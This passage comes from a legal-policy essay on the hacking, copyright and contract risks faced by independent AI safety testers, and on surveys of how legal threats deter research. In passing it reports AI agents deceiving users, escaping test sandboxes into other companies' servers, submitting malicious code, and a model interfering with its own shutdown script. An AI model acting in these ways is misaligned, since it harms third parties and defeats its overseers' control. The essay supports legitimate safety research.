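Albert and colleagues also consider a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects something like a name. Orin Kerr, who generally favours a narrow reading of the CFAA, thinks SQL injection is illegal. But a form that executes a visitor's commands is malfunctioning, while a chatbot is supposed to follow its customers' instructions, so anyone who relies on the comparison is assuming much of what they need to prove.

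A company could instead invoke paragraph (a)(5)(A), which covers intentionally causing damage by transmitting code or commands. A prompt may well count as a "command", because one federal court has read that part of the act as covering anything a person sends to get a computer to act. The company would still have to show damage, and courts generally don't count disclosing information as damage. Any files the agent deletes in her simulated office are her own. She would be in more danger if she knowingly sent so many automated requests that the service stopped working for other people.

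In February 2024, OpenAI told a federal court that *The New York Times* had hacked ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts". OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's copyright suit, not bringing a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so the court did not need to decide whether the prompting amounted to hacking. In 2025, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* still called the act's application to adversarial attacks on AI "a significant open question".

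### A new account after a suspension

Some weeks later the company's software flags her prompts and suspends her account. She opens a second one with a different e-mail address and payment card. This makes her CFAA risk much more serious, because of a dispute between two social networks.

The main opinion in the case usually called *Facebook v. Power Ventures* is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016). Power ran a website that collected a person's contacts from several networks on one page. In December 2008 it began a promotion in which users let it send invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter on 1 December and then blocked Power's IP address. Power switched addresses and continued until late January.

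Power did not violate the CFAA before it received the letter, because it could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. After that, it was accessing Facebook's computers without authorization. The judges compared this to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him, he cannot go back in just because he has the key, since he needs the bank's permission to enter as well as his friend's permission to open the box.

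Under settled law in the western states, a researcher is in much the same position as Power if the AI company writes to her personally and tells her to stop using its service. Using a colleague's login would not help, since the court said that neither "technological gamesmanship" nor a third party's help excuses someone whose permission has ended.

Most suspended customers receive an automatic message, and the law on those is less clear. The court expressly left open what happens when a "boilerplate revocation" follows a breach of a website's terms. It also said that getting around an IP block does not by itself make access unauthorized, because the person may not know about the block or may think a roommate caused it. A suspension notice does reach the right person, but she could argue that it closed one account without banning her from the service, especially if it invited her to appeal.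 Anthropic's rule against banned users opening new accounts weakens that argument. However, the rule is only a term of service, and the court contrasted Facebook's individual letter with the "permission skirmishes" of ordinary users.

An independent tester should not expect much help from the Ninth Circuit's 2026 decision on Perplexity's shopping agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Perplexity it would not authorize the company's AI products, and that Perplexity declined to have its agent identify itself in a way Amazon could block. Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* to grant Amazon an injunction, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court vacated the injunction because Perplexity's customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on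 Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. That distinction works against the tester because she is the customer.

Once her permission ends, even harmless prompts can create liability, because each one obtains information from a computer she may not use. She can also be liable under the parts of paragraph (a)(5) that apply only to people without authorization. Albert and colleagues suggest that the company's costs in responding to a leak could then be enough for liability under paragraph (a)(5)(C), but the statute requires damage as well as loss.

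The amount a researcher could owe is uncertain. Facebook met the $5,000 threshold with the hours its staff spent investigating and responding, although some courts have since limited "loss" to technical harm. The trial court first awarded Facebook about $3 million, partly under an anti-spam law that the Ninth Circuit found Power had not broken. A later update to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016) reports that in 2017 the trial court counted only what happened after the letter and awarded almost $80,000 under the CFAA. That included the cost of trying to persuade Power to stop. Power's founder was personally liable because he had directed the campaign, so the researcher could not protect herself just by setting up a company to run the tests.

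Section 1201 adds little risk here, since the new password is valid. But the company might allege fraud if she gave a false name to get the account. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* is about this kind of problem, where research involves some deception. She would answer that she paid the full price and was not trying to cheat the company out of money or property.

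#### What the charging policy leaves out

Before a company suspends an independent tester's account, the Justice Department's charging policy protects her as a customer who has only broken a public service's terms, and perhaps also as a good-faith security researcher. After a letter clearly revoking her access, she loses the first protection and has to rely on the second, which may not cover her work.

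The Department of Justice's policy protects only work done solely on "a security flaw or vulnerability". Some sabotage would qualify. An agent that leaks passwords or quietly corrupts a customer's database threatens the confidentiality and integrity of information, which the policy lists among the things it is meant to protect. An agent that falsely says it has finished a task, or one that ranks job applicants by race, is harder to fit under the policy because nobody has broken in and an attacker may have no use for the fault.

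The definition's mention of "safety" would give her only a weak argument, because it concerns how researchers must use their results, not what they may look for. The word "solely" is another obstacle, since a project on deception does not become security research just because it might also turn up a security flaw.

HackerOne asked the department to fix this on 16 April 2024, the day before the Copyright Office's hearing on AI research. Its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) pointed out that the policy was written for security and that testers now also looked for bias, toxic content, misinformation and "other algorithmic flaws". HackerOne wanted the policy to expressly protect good-faith testing for such harms but still let prosecutors charge people who extort companies or take large volumes of data.

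The nearest thing to a reply was a speech that autumn by Nicole Argentieri, one of the three officials the letter was addressed to. In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, she said that independent testing of AI was essential and could also guard against discrimination and other harmful results. She announced that the department was revising its 2017 advice on vulnerability disclosure programs to cover AI, and would ask researchers about their worries over criminal law. HackerOne (2024) welcomed this. But the advice is for organisations that run disclosure programs and does not cover whom prosecutors should charge.

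HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, submitted to the White House science office in October 2025, said that "no action" had yet extended protection to the broader research. The Justice Manual still had its 2022 wording in May 2026. The Justice Department has supported this kind of testing in a public speech, so a prosecution over a bias study would be surprising. But the speech is now in the department's online archive, under a warning that the content may be outdated.

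### Training a small model on the answers

By now she has several thousand transcripts, and in some of them the agent misleads its user. She trains a small open model on them to see whether it learns to mislead users too. She can examine this model's weights, unlike those of the original.

The CFAA is not much of a problem. It punishes obtaining information without permission, and she had permission when she obtained these answers. The courts decided *Nosal* and *Van Buren* on this distinction between how someone obtains information and how she later uses it. The charging policy likewise requires prosecutors to prove more than that a defendant "subsequently misused information" she was entitled to get. This reasoning would not protect her for transcripts she collected after a letter told her to stay away.

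The small model doesn't create a CFAA problem either, since its developer published the weights and she runs it on her own machine. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* finds it a stretch to call even retraining such a model to remove its safeguards hacking, because the provider has already given the user the entire model. Section 1201 also doesn't help the company, because no technical lock protects an answer it has already sent her.

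If the transcripts came from Claude and she had no permission, she has broken her contract with Anthropic, which bans training any model on its outputs, even a tiny one built for safety research. OpenAI bans only training models meant as alternatives to its own. A small model that imitates one kind of sabotage is unlikely to count as one, though she would weaken her position by releasing it as a general assistant.

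A company that sued would have trouble proving what it had lost, so it might prefer to ask a judge to order her to delete the model. Federal copyright law can displace state-law claims that merely duplicate copyright, and she could argue that it overrides the clause. Courts differ on how far that principle applies to contracts, so she can't count on this defence. People who download the model from her have usually made no promise to Anthropic about her transcripts.

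Trade-secret law is a more remote risk. OpenAI could argue that the tester broke her promise not to try to discover the components of its models, but it would have to explain how behaviour that any paying customer can observe is a secret.

### When the agent enters someone else's computer

A tester may find from the logs that an agent she meant to keep inside a simulated office has reached the internet and entered a company's server. The company did not consent to this, and the AI developer cannot consent on its behalf. Even if the developer had adopted HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, it would not cover the intrusion, because it applies only to systems the adopting organisation owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026).

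Similar accidents at large laboratories made this question urgent in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In September *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) cited a report that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies in May.

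#### Who accessed the computer

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. During the Perplexity appeal, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. The court avoided the question by holding that an agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Under that holding, only a person can be responsible for the access.

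Perplexity's customers had asked the agent to shop at Amazon, so they could reasonably be described as the ones accessing it. The researcher, however, did not choose the server her agent entered. She is a more obvious defendant than the developer because she set up the test and started the agent. But the developer trained the model and may run it on its own machines. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be the one accessing a computer. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, added that courts would now have to look closely at what the developer does, without a clear rule to guide them.

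#### Whether she meant to

The access must be intentional, so identifying the tester as the person responsible for it is not enough. Courts have described an intentional result as a person's "conscious objective", and her objective was to stay out of the server.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, sees more room for liability under paragraph (a)(5)(B), which covers people who recklessly cause damage. It argues that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could be reckless. It also cites two cases. In 1991 an appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers without further direction. In 2021 a judge let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update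 that had unintended effects on a customer's car.

These authorities are weaker than they look because paragraph (a)(5)(B) still requires that the person "intentionally accesses" the computer without authorization. Recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. Morris wrote a program to spread to other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car, so both intended the access even though they did not intend the harm. The researcher intended neither. Cohen and colleagues themselves say that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

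Her legal position gets worse if she has had warning of what the agent may do. If it leaves the simulated office on the third run and she continues to three hundred to learn how often this happens, a prosecutor could argue that she knew what the program would do and chose to run it again. A prosecutor could make a similar argument if she watches the agent enter the server and lets it continue to see what it does next. She should stop it at that point, even though what follows may be the most scientifically interesting part of the experiment.

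The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 raises the question of what legal risk an evaluator takes when it tests a model it did not build. According to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. If a project accepts contributions from anyone, sending it code may not be unauthorized access. An American prosecutor would look instead to the ban on transmitting code with intent to cause damage, and would need to find a person who had that intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also requires a person to know that the access is unauthorized, which would be hard to prove if nobody expected the model to submit the code.

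Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. This assumption currently favours the researcher, but that may change. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order directing the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order cannot remove the requirement of intent, but it may make prosecutors more willing to bring cases where intent is unclear.

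#### Claims that do not require intent

The server's owner would do better to sue for negligence, which requires only that the tester was careless and that her carelessness caused harm the law compensates. The Ninth Circuit stressed that its Perplexity ruling did not decide tort claims. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A decision in that case could influence what judges expect of anyone who tests a capable agent.

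Much of the political argument is about the AI laboratories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI developers should be "liable for what they build and generate", and opposed the exemptions they wanted. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) want new laws to address unreasonable risks to the public's security, and refer to tests by an "AI developer or deployer". An independent researcher who runs an agent could be a deployer, so a law written with OpenAI in mind might also apply to her, even though she doesn't have OpenAI's lawyers or insurance.

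Almost no one has explored how Section 1201 applies here. If the agent broke the encryption on copyrighted files, their owner might sue, and the civil ban on circumvention does not expressly require intent. The owner would still have to show that the researcher, and not just her tool, had circumvented the encryption. The security exemption would not protect her, because she neither acquired the server nor had permission to test it.

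Under OpenAI's terms, the researcher is also responsible to the company for what an agent does on her behalf. Cohen and colleagues advise businesses to record, before a test, what risks they considered and how they planned to contain the model. The researcher would be wise to do the same, provided she follows her plan. If she wrote that the agent might escape and then tested it on a computer with an open internet connection, her note would be strong evidence of recklessness.

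### Publishing the transcripts

She now wants to publish the prompts, the agent's answers and her conclusions. The CFAA has little bearing on this. In McDanel's case, the government gave up the theory that revealing a flaw damages a computer, and Judge O'Toole rejected a similar argument when he let the MIT students talk about Boston's subway tickets. Albert and colleagues cite his remark at that hearing that the statute lists "information" beside programs, code and commands, which suggests that Congress meant something technical, not a talk. The same reasoning should protect a transcript.

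Prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards need more care, because other people can use them. Park and Albert say that the First Amendment protects publishing code in many circumstances, including when the code illustrates a vulnerability, but that the risk grows if the author specifically intends the code for criminal use. They suggest reporting the problem first, limiting what the published example can do, and keeping records of its purpose. For the researcher, that might mean publishing every prompt from the simulated office except a string that also gets the model to write working malware.

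If the Register of Copyrights is right that jailbreak prompts do not circumvent anything, a collection of them is not an illegal tool under section 1201. Most of the contractual arguments against a tester are weak too, including one based on Anthropic's "reputational harms" clause. The tester has a more definite obligation if she reports her findings through Anthropic's disclosure policy, in which Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability, or even that it exists, without notifying the company.

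Defamation law gives an independent tester a reason to write carefully. If a transcript shows the agent telling its user that it ran a test, and a log shows that it didn't, she has strong evidence of a false claim in that run. To write that the company knew its product deceived customers, she needs evidence of what the company knew. She should also give the model's version and the number of runs, so that readers don't take her account of one experiment as a claim about the current product, which may be false.

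Her private messages may also become public. Park and Albert warn that people who dislike a piece of research have used open-records laws to demand large amounts of e-mail from public universities. She does not work for one, but these laws could cover her correspondence with a collaborator who does.

Publication can also expose her to legal claims over the earlier steps. Dated transcripts may show that she used a second account after the company had told her to leave, or that she left the agent running after it had entered the server. Power Ventures lost partly because of its own emails, in which executives discussed Facebook's blocks and how to evade them. If the transcripts contain data from the stranger's server, she should remove it and tell the server's owner before she publishes.

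The developer may respond to a tester's paper with a letter withdrawing her permission to use its models. The court in *Power Ventures* did not ask whether Facebook had a good reason for its letter. A developer that simply dislikes her results could therefore make it legally dangerous for her to repeat the experiment on its next model, without challenging the published study.

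## How much research legal threats prevent

Nobody knows how much research legal threats have stopped. A researcher who drops a project because of a lawyer's letter publishes nothing, and usually only a few colleagues ever hear about it. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also point out that people often have several reasons for dropping a project and may not know how much the law mattered.

This lack of evidence helps people who want to keep the current rules. In the copyright rulemaking that ended in 2015, the Software Alliance objected that supporters of a security exemption had put "very little in the record" to show that researchers were avoiding work. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues designed their 2017 study partly to answer that objection. The Register of Copyrights gave a similar reason in 2024 for refusing an exemption for AI research.

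### Threats that became public

disclose.io's archive, *Research Threats*, lists 75 confirmed incidents dated from August 2000 to May 2026, but surveys suggest that most threats never reach it. Of the 110 researchers who completed Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' survey, 24 had received a legal threat. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 researchers and 22 journalists, and about half of the researchers had received at least one. The archive has seven incidents dated 2021 and none dated 2025, but the drop may only mean that people sent in fewer reports.

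The threats that become public are also unusual. In 2011 Carrier IQ, which made monitoring software for phones, sent a cease-and-desist letter to Trevor Eckhart, who had shown how much the software logged, but withdrew it after bad publicity. In 2021 a German political party, the CDU, filed a criminal complaint against Lilith Wittmann for exposing flaws in its campaign app, then withdrew it and apologised after a public outcry. Researchers who get this kind of attention have a good chance of winning, but those who quietly delete a draft don't get it. The public cases therefore probably make threats look less effective than they are.

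The total also depends on what the editors count. They include letters that nobody followed up and documented threats to withdraw money, but may leave out companies that use the DMCA broadly. Some entries are doubtful examples of threats against security research, such as a dispute over internet addresses containing the chip designer Arm's name. The editors leave Bret McDanel out of the 75 and put him in a separate list of people who "crossed the line". They mention his 16-month sentence but not that the court reversed his conviction.

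Even a complete count of the research that legal threats prevented would not measure how long they delayed other work. In 2013 the High Court in London barred Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham from publishing flaws that let an attacker start Volkswagen's luxury cars. His paper came out two years later, so Volkswagen's customers had to wait that long for information about their cars.

#### Columbus and Connor Goodwolf

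The archive's most recent lawsuit by an American public body began in 2024. On 18 July the city of Columbus, Ohio, found signs of an intrusion in its computers. A ransomware group called Rhysida had stolen 6.5 terabytes of data and demanded nearly $2 million. Connor Goodwolf, a Columbus security researcher, examined the stolen data on the dark web, which people reach with special software. He told a local television station how much the group had taken. The files included driving-licence information and prosecution records that identified crime victims.

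The city sued Goodwolf for damages, alleging invasion of privacy, negligence and civil conversion (wrongfully taking or using someone else's property). It asked for $25,000, with the final amount to be decided at trial, and obtained a restraining order that stopped him from discussing the stolen data further.

Columbus had a legitimate reason to stop people from spreading crime victims' records. But Goodwolf had not stolen them, and residents needed to know whether criminals had their information. An order against republishing the files would have protected the victims while still letting him describe what kinds of records the files contained. Even for this well-publicised case, the archive's entry is incomplete. It lists a final pretrial conference for 18 September 2025 but no outcome.

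### Asking companies for permission

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues avoided some of these problems by starting with companies instead of threats. They chose 75 makers of consumer electronics and software and picked one product from each, such as a printer, a drone or a smart-home device. Four established security researchers, two at universities and two independent, e-mailed the companies for permission to test the products. In about half of the e-mails, they mentioned that the work might involve circumvention under the DMCA.

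The project had trouble finding people to send the e-mails. Two academics and an independent researcher agreed to take part and then withdrew. Two of the three feared that companies would retaliate, because they or their staff often dealt with manufacturers and companies funded some of their work. The risk of losing funding may therefore deter researchers even when no lawyer has contacted them.

Of the thirty-six companies that replied, fifteen gave permission, five refused, and ten discussed the request without reaching a decision. The researchers ended the other six exchanges, mostly because the company wanted to talk by telephone and the study allowed only written answers. Only two companies gave permission without conditions. Most wanted advance notice of any flaws. Other conditions could limit the researchers' freedom to publish, as four companies wanted editorial control over what they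 published and two required a non-disclosure agreement.

The academics did much better than the independents. Leaving out those six exchanges and companies that might never have received a request, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that companies granted 13 of 33 requests from academics and two of 20 from independents. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. All five refusals went to academics, because most companies ignored the independents. Requests that mentioned the DMCA succeeded a little less often, but that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

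The comparison is weaker than it looks. The independent researcher in the United States did not send follow-up letters, so the study had to leave out the 14 companies that ignored that researcher's e-mails. At least 17 of the remaining 20 requests came from one person in the European Union, whom American companies may have ignored for being abroad or for some other reason that would not apply to independent researchers in general.

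A company that ignores an e-mail asking for permission has not made a threat either, but its silence can be enough to end a project, because people who ask are usually trying to reassure themselves, an employer or a lawyer. The company may never object to the research, and much of this testing did not need its permission after the copyright exemption took effect in 2016.

### What researchers report about their own work

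The same team invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a short survey. To avoid leading them, it mixed a statement about legal worries with four other reasons for not studying a product, such as its unpopularity or a lack of computing power. Respondents were about one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others.

More than 38% of respondents agreed that legal concerns had made them decide not to study something. About half had feared legal action over their research, and about a quarter of all respondents said that this fear had made them change or abandon a project. Two people had been sued. In written comments, one person admitted to keeping a flaw secret for a decade and another to destroying their notes. Others had published anonymously or gone to a journalist.

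These answers are not entirely consistent. Among people who said they had never feared legal action, a quarter still agreed that legal concerns had led them to avoid a target. They may have read the two questions differently, or counted a product they rejected before they had anything to fear. The true share for this group could reasonably be anywhere between a quarter and two-fifths, and the group may not be typical. Only 158 of the people invited opened the survey. Researchers with a legal grievance had more reason to reply, while anyone who had left the field because of a threat was less likely to be on the mailing lists.

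The NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group, a working group of companies, researchers and civil-liberties organisations brought together by NTIA, ran a larger survey in 2016. It covered 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States. The group's report, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, found that 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% generally did coordinate their disclosures, and only 4% typically told nobody.

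The two results are compatible, because a researcher who usually reports flaws can still keep quiet about one that involves a company known for suing. The survey also asked mainly about reporting, so it would miss somebody who avoided studying a product altogether. The group expected its respondents to already know about disclosure, since it had recruited them through the press, social media and personal contacts.

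The most recent survey, by the journalists Dissent Doe (a pseudonym) and Whittaker, ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Of the people who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work, which suggests that more than a third did. Threats from criminals had less effect, even though some were death threats. Of the researchers threatened by criminals, 85% left their findings unchanged.

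Legal threats are more effective than death threats, partly because few people who received threats of violence found them credible. Researchers also often do not decide for themselves how to respond to a legal threat. Some respondents said that their employer had retracted the work to avoid fighting a lawsuit. Others had no employer or lawyer to support them.

In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work. This figure includes journalists and counts threats from criminals as well as lawyers, so it does not show the effect of legal threats alone. Doe and Whittaker advertised the survey as being about threats, and they acknowledged that people who had been threatened might have been more willing to respond.

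### Which legal risks researchers name

Interviews can show how legal threats deter researchers, but not how often. The Center for Democracy & Technology interviewed about twenty security researchers for a 2018 study. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reported that the center found some of them through earlier interviewees. The participants may therefore have shared the same worries.

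Nearly half of the researchers described the DMCA as a significant risk, according to Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is*. Most of those who mentioned the statute were confident they could tell when it might apply, but few knew what it then allowed. Some researchers avoided any product that required them to accept terms of service, fearing prosecution under the CFAA if they broke them. Others thought such terms were unenforceable and carried on.

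The second group was too optimistic about contracts, but *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's charging policy have given the first group less to fear than before. The 2016 and 2017 surveys also predate those changes. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* describes the risks under the CFAA, the DMCA and contract law as better understood than before and "in some respects considerably improved".

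Legal caution sometimes protected other people and did little harm to the research. When scanning networks, some interviewees labelled their traffic so that the networks' owners could see who was responsible, and collected as little data as possible. A count of projects that researchers changed for legal reasons would include projects like these.

#### The 2026 interview study

In a larger study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risks in the United States or the United Kingdom. The interviews covered 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble.

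*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, ranks the legal risks by how often participants mentioned them. Contract law came first by a wide margin, mostly because of terms of service. The CFAA was next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Fraud comes up when a researcher uses a false identity, for example to see which advertisements a platform shows to different people.

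This ranking reflects how often people run into a risk, not how much harm it does. Contract claims are usually minor, but almost every study of an online service, including a closed AI model, involves terms that the researcher might break. It also helps explain why better copyright exemptions and a narrower CFAA have not removed researchers' fear. But the interviews covered thirty years of incidents, so they cannot show whether contracts became the main worry only after the other risks declined.

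Participants described abandoning projects, cancelling talks and avoiding whole areas of research. Some kept flaws secret, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Legal threats meant to keep flaws out of the news could also lead to their sale. According to *Above the Parapets*, disclose.io's account of the study, three participants said that buyers had offered them large sums for their silence and the flaws they had found, and sometimes they could not tell who the buyer was. One researcher who refused told the interviewers that the money could have moved their entire family to a better neighbourhood.

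Disclose.io goes too far in saying that stockpiling happens "at scale", because interviews with 36 people cannot establish that. Disclose.io also has an interest in the subject, since the paper recommends that companies use its help. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park invited people with good, bad and mixed experiences, including anyone who had needed to think seriously about legal risk even if nothing came of it. The invitation covered more than the worst cases but left out people who had never worried about the law. Park and Thomas present the work as qualitative, and Pisaniello and colleagues warn against comparing the experiences numerically.

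AI may change how much it matters when a researcher keeps a flaw quiet. Disclose.io cites Anthropic's report that it had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects and that developers had patched only 97 of those vulnerabilities. If attackers can search this quickly, they are more likely to find the flaw themselves. But defenders can use the same tools, so the public may depend less on that one researcher.

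#### Who gets help

Access to a lawyer made a large difference. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that appearing on a researcher's behalf was often enough to make a company back down. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were mostly pleased with the result. Those who relied on their institution's lawyers had more mixed experiences, because those lawyers work for the institution. Some universities defended their staff against letters and lawsuits, but others pressured researchers to stop.

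People who had worked in both universities and companies generally felt better protected in companies. The 2017 result, however, was that academics were more successful at getting permission. A university's name may help a researcher get an answer from a manufacturer, but the university may not support the researcher if the manufacturer later complains. Independent researchers may have neither an institution's name nor its support.

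Research on social media has recently become riskier, particularly when it annoys politicians or powerful companies. One participant described a university that, under political pressure, closed whole research programmes and laid people off, which better hacking laws would not have prevented.

### Actions against people who test AI models

None of the 75 incidents in disclose.io's archive involves testing an AI model. As of December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have sued a good-faith safety researcher for testing its models. OpenAI came closest when it accused *The New York Times* of hacking, but it did so as part of its legal defence, and against a newspaper rather than a safety researcher.

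AI companies can close a researcher's account instead of suing, as other companies have done to security researchers. In 2016 Chad Scira privately showed Chase Bank a flaw that let customers create unlimited reward points. By his account, the bank then cancelled his credit card and a relative's. He did not make this public until 2020, and the archive would have no record of it if he had stayed silent.

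The best-documented AI case is still Midjourney's repeated suspension of Reid Southen, who finished his investigation anyway. Longpre and colleagues reasonably withheld most details of the other suspensions they knew of, but this means no one else can judge whether the companies had a good reason for them.

In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was emailing users who tried to make its new o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, and threatening to cut off their access. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounties for generative AI, received one of the emails and complained that it got in the way of his safety testing.

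There is less evidence of abandoned research. The clearest examples are the *Masterkey* jailbreak study, which cut back its tests of Baidu's chatbot partly because of account suspensions, and Longpre's unanswered e-mail to OpenAI about its terms. The response to Longpre's e-mail was more like the silence independent researchers met in 2017 than the letter Felten received.

### Tests with and without an agreement

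Outsiders have nevertheless published many tests of closed models. Some of these tests were done by agreement with the developer, however, so they reveal little about whether the law deters researchers who don't have permission.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI let METR read the model's hidden reasoning, but its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. Four of the manufacturers in the 2017 study had asked for similar control. OpenAI had some justification for the review, because it had given METR confidential information, but readers cannot tell what the report would have contained without it.

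Researchers who work under an agreement with a developer sometimes publish unflattering results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with developers to test their models, published its report on Claude Mythos 5's malicious code even though the incident embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute. A government institute risks less by offending a developer than a small nonprofit that needs access to the next model.

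Researchers can also do important work as ordinary customers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes interfered with a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Any paying customer could use o3 through the programming interface, and OpenAI is not known to have taken action over the experiment. *Masterkey* reported no trouble with the American companies whose chatbots it tested.

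Experiments can go undone for reasons other than the law. Outsiders rarely study the full hidden reasoning of a closed model, but a promise not to sue usually wouldn't be enough to let them read it, because the developer has to provide it. By contrast, a researcher whose test requires a second account after a ban can open one, but may decide not to for fear of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### How strong the deterrent is

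One could conclude from this evidence that legal threats prevent little research. Most people in Doe and Whittaker's survey did not change their work after a threat. Of the researchers in the 2017 survey who had feared legal action, almost a third said legal concerns had not kept them from working on a target. AI developers have not sued safety researchers, and several outside teams have published unflattering results. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

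This is a good argument against the idea that the law has closed the field, but it doesn't account as well for projects that never started. Published tests come from people the risk did not stop, and a company that has never sued can still deter researchers with its terms. In the 2017 survey, only two people had been defendants, while about 30 had changed or abandoned a project out of fear.

At the other extreme, surveys could miss most of the deterrence. Every survey omits people who left the field, and nobody has surveyed AI testers the way Gamero-Garrido and colleagues surveyed security researchers. But the surveys could also exaggerate the deterrence, because the people most troubled by legal threats may be the most willing to talk about them.

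The evidence best fits the view that legal threats deter some researchers and some experiments much more than others. An employed researcher who sends ordinary prompts through a paid account takes a small risk, and researchers in that position have published a good deal. An independent researcher who wants to extract hidden reasoning, return after a ban or train a model on a developer's outputs has more to lose and often has no one to ask for help. The cases of Southen, Figueroa and the Baidu test all involved methods that companies try to block. Three cases cannot prove the pattern, though, and technical limits and lack of money also prevent some of this work.

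Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating the 2017 permission study with AI developers. University and independent researchers would send the same proposals and count how many the companies approved, refused or ignored. Some proposals would need only ordinary prompts, while others would need jailbreaks or access to hidden reasoning. The results would not include people who never ask for permission, but they would show whether independent testers are as likely to be ignored as they were in 2017.
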